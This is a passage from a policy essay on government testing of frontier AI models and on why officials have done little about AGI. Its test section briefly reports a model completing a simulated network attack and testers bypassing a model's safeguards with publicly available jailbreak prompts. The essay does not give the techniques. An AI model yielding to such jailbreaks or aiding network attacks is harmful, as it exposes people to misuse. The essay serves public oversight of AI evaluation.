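Companies also write some of the tests meant for officials to use. In October the data company Scale AI published a test of chemical risks called DualChem through a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as a tool for government agencies. Meta bought almost half of Scale in 2025. A good test is useful whoever writes it, but officials need enough expertise of their own to notice what it leaves out.

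In June a House committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). If the bill became law, the administration could no longer abolish the centre with a memo, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

The British institute's larger budget allowed it to test Mythos itself. In April 2026 it reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. British ministers therefore didn't have to rely on Anthropic's description of its model, though the institute still needed Anthropic's permission to run the test.

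The EU's AI Office has strong powers but a short record of testing. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. To build its expertise, the Commission sought contractors for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including on loss of control.

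Unlike the US and Britain, China requires companies to register public chatbots with its internet regulator before launch. The regulator mainly tests for forbidden political content, so a model could pass every test and still be very good at designing weapons.

### One test from start to finish

The American and British governments jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. The test is old by AI standards, but both governments published enough about it for readers to follow it from beginning to end.

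In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let the US institute examine major new models before and after release. Anthropic then gave both institutes an upgraded version of the model before releasing it to the public. Anthropic decided when testing could start and could have ended the arrangement.

The testers examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as how well its safeguards worked. On a set of public hacking challenges, the model did about as well as the best models already available. American testers also tried jailbreaks that anyone could have found online, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering forbidden questions, and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases.

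Anthropic released the model on 22 October. The institutes published their findings four weeks later and warned that the tests were preliminary. The safeguards did badly, but this had no legal consequences because neither institute could delay a release or order a change. Releasing the model was probably harmless, since similar tricks worked on other companies' models and this one wasn't capable enough to help much with a catastrophe. The institutes would have had no more power over a model that was capable enough.

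Publication was also voluntary. The agreements didn't provide for public transparency or cover every frontier AI company, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US centre also leads the evaluations of Google, Microsoft and xAI models under the May 2026 agreements with those companies, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. More companies now take part than in 2024, but outsiders learn less about the results, because the centre now says little publicly and the NSA's benchmarks are classified.

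If a test went badly today, the US government would have to improvise. It could use export controls, as it did with Anthropic's models, or privately press the company to hold the model back. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary system. A company might offer less access to its models if it saw a rival lose sales after a government found the rival's model too capable.

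Even a well-run test can't confirm a claim like "AGI within three years", because testers can examine only models that exist. But they can check whether a company's earlier forecasts came true and measure how quickly each model improves on the last. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should accept AI's results based on evidence it can verify rather than "institutional faith". Officials could get some of that evidence about AGI by testing how much of a company's own research its models can do.

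### The advisers Congress gave up

Members of Congress are less able than the president to check company claims, because most of the government's testers work for him. Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it set up in 1972 with a board split evenly between the parties and the two chambers. The office had about 140 permanent staff and cost roughly $20 million a year by the 1990s, twice the testing centre's present budget even without adjusting for inflation. It produced around 750 studies over 23 years.

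The office could contradict a president and his contractors. In 1984, when President Reagan was promoting a space-based shield against nuclear missiles, it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to base policy on. Legislators who had heard only from the Pentagon and the companies hoping to build the shield could now quote someone who had checked the physics and had no financial interest in the project.

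Republicans stopped funding the office in 1995, after winning control of Congress on a promise to shrink government. They also considered its work too slow, and some thought it biased. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

In 2019 the House included $6 million in a spending bill to restart Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Representative Mark Takano proposed a modernised version of the office that would answer members' questions more quickly. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the question, recommended expanding existing agencies instead and adding a small office of science advisers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a larger science and technology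 team in 2019.

These agencies do useful work. The Congressional Research Service explained the June order's weaknesses within about five weeks, in a few clear pages. But its analysts worked from public documents and had no model to examine. A revived technology office would have the same problem unless Congress gave it the right to examine models. A study that took 18 months could also describe models that companies had already replaced.

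### Four explanations for doing little

Governments have heard warnings about AGI for several years. They have responded with some testing and security measures, but apart from the EU, they have imposed few legal duties related to it. At least four explanations are possible, and each implies different behavior by officials.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | Officials do more once someone explains or demonstrates the danger |
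| Honest disagreement about the forecast | Officials give reasons for doubt, pay for cheap precautions and change course as evidence arrives |
| Rivalry with China | Officials take AGI seriously, reject anything that slows their own companies and accept safety measures that don't |
| Capture | Policy follows what companies want even where neither doubt nor China requires it |

Ignorance would explain why many members of Congress have no recorded view on AI, and why officials moved so quickly once they saw what Mythos could do. The order for a training curriculum also suggests that the White House sees a gap in its staff's knowledge. But Buchanan understood the forecast, and the administration he served in still prepared little for the loss of jobs. Ignorance doesn't explain Britain well either, since its government has one of the best testing bodies in the world and still hasn't passed the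 law it promised.

Some officials may sincerely doubt that AGI is near. This is consistent with the reasons David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan gave for their doubts in 2025. It is also consistent with the Action Plan's support for evaluations and interpretability, which would be worth having even if AGI were decades away.

Doubt about AGI is a less convincing reason for the testing centre's small budget. Suppose an official gives AGI only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, and thinks that being unprepared for it would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion. Running the centre for those five years costs $50 million, or 0.1% of that. Doubling its budget would be worthwhile if it reduced the expected loss by another 0.1%. The inputs are invented, but an official would need to be extremely sure that AGI was far away, or that the centre was useless, to conclude that the extra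 money wasn't worth spending.

The clearest evidence that rivalry influenced policy comes from 21 May 2026, when Trump called off that day's planned signing of an earlier version of the June order, which included a 90-day review. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as not wanting to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". The final order shortened the review, which reduced the delay but kept the government's early look at new models. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment follows the same reasoning.

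The same episode is also evidence that AI companies have captured the government. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump reportedly rejected the draft after Sacks raised concerns. Sacks had left his White House post by then but was still an AI investor. The large companies also helped settle the unpublished framework and may yet write their own standards. But a captured government would hardly have put export controls on Anthropic. It might also have given the testing centre the extra money and support that, according to ABC News, OpenAI asked policymakers to provide.

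Companies argue against regulation by pointing to China, so it is hard to tell whether an official who shortens a review fears Beijing or is doing the industry a favour. The two motives are easiest to tell apart when a measure would burden companies without giving China an advantage. For example, Congress could require companies to tell the government when AI starts doing most of their research. The paperwork would delay a company by a few hours at most, so fear of China would be a weak reason to refuse the requirement.

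They also differ over measures that help both a company and China. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied him for access to the Chinese market. A government that thought it was racing China to AGI would ordinarily want to keep such chips for itself, since computing power limits both how good a model can get and how many copies its owner can run. The administration argued that Chinese firms would otherwise buy from Huawei and stop depending on American technology. This strategy makes sense if AI spreads slowly through the economy over decades, but is very risky if AGI is a few years away.
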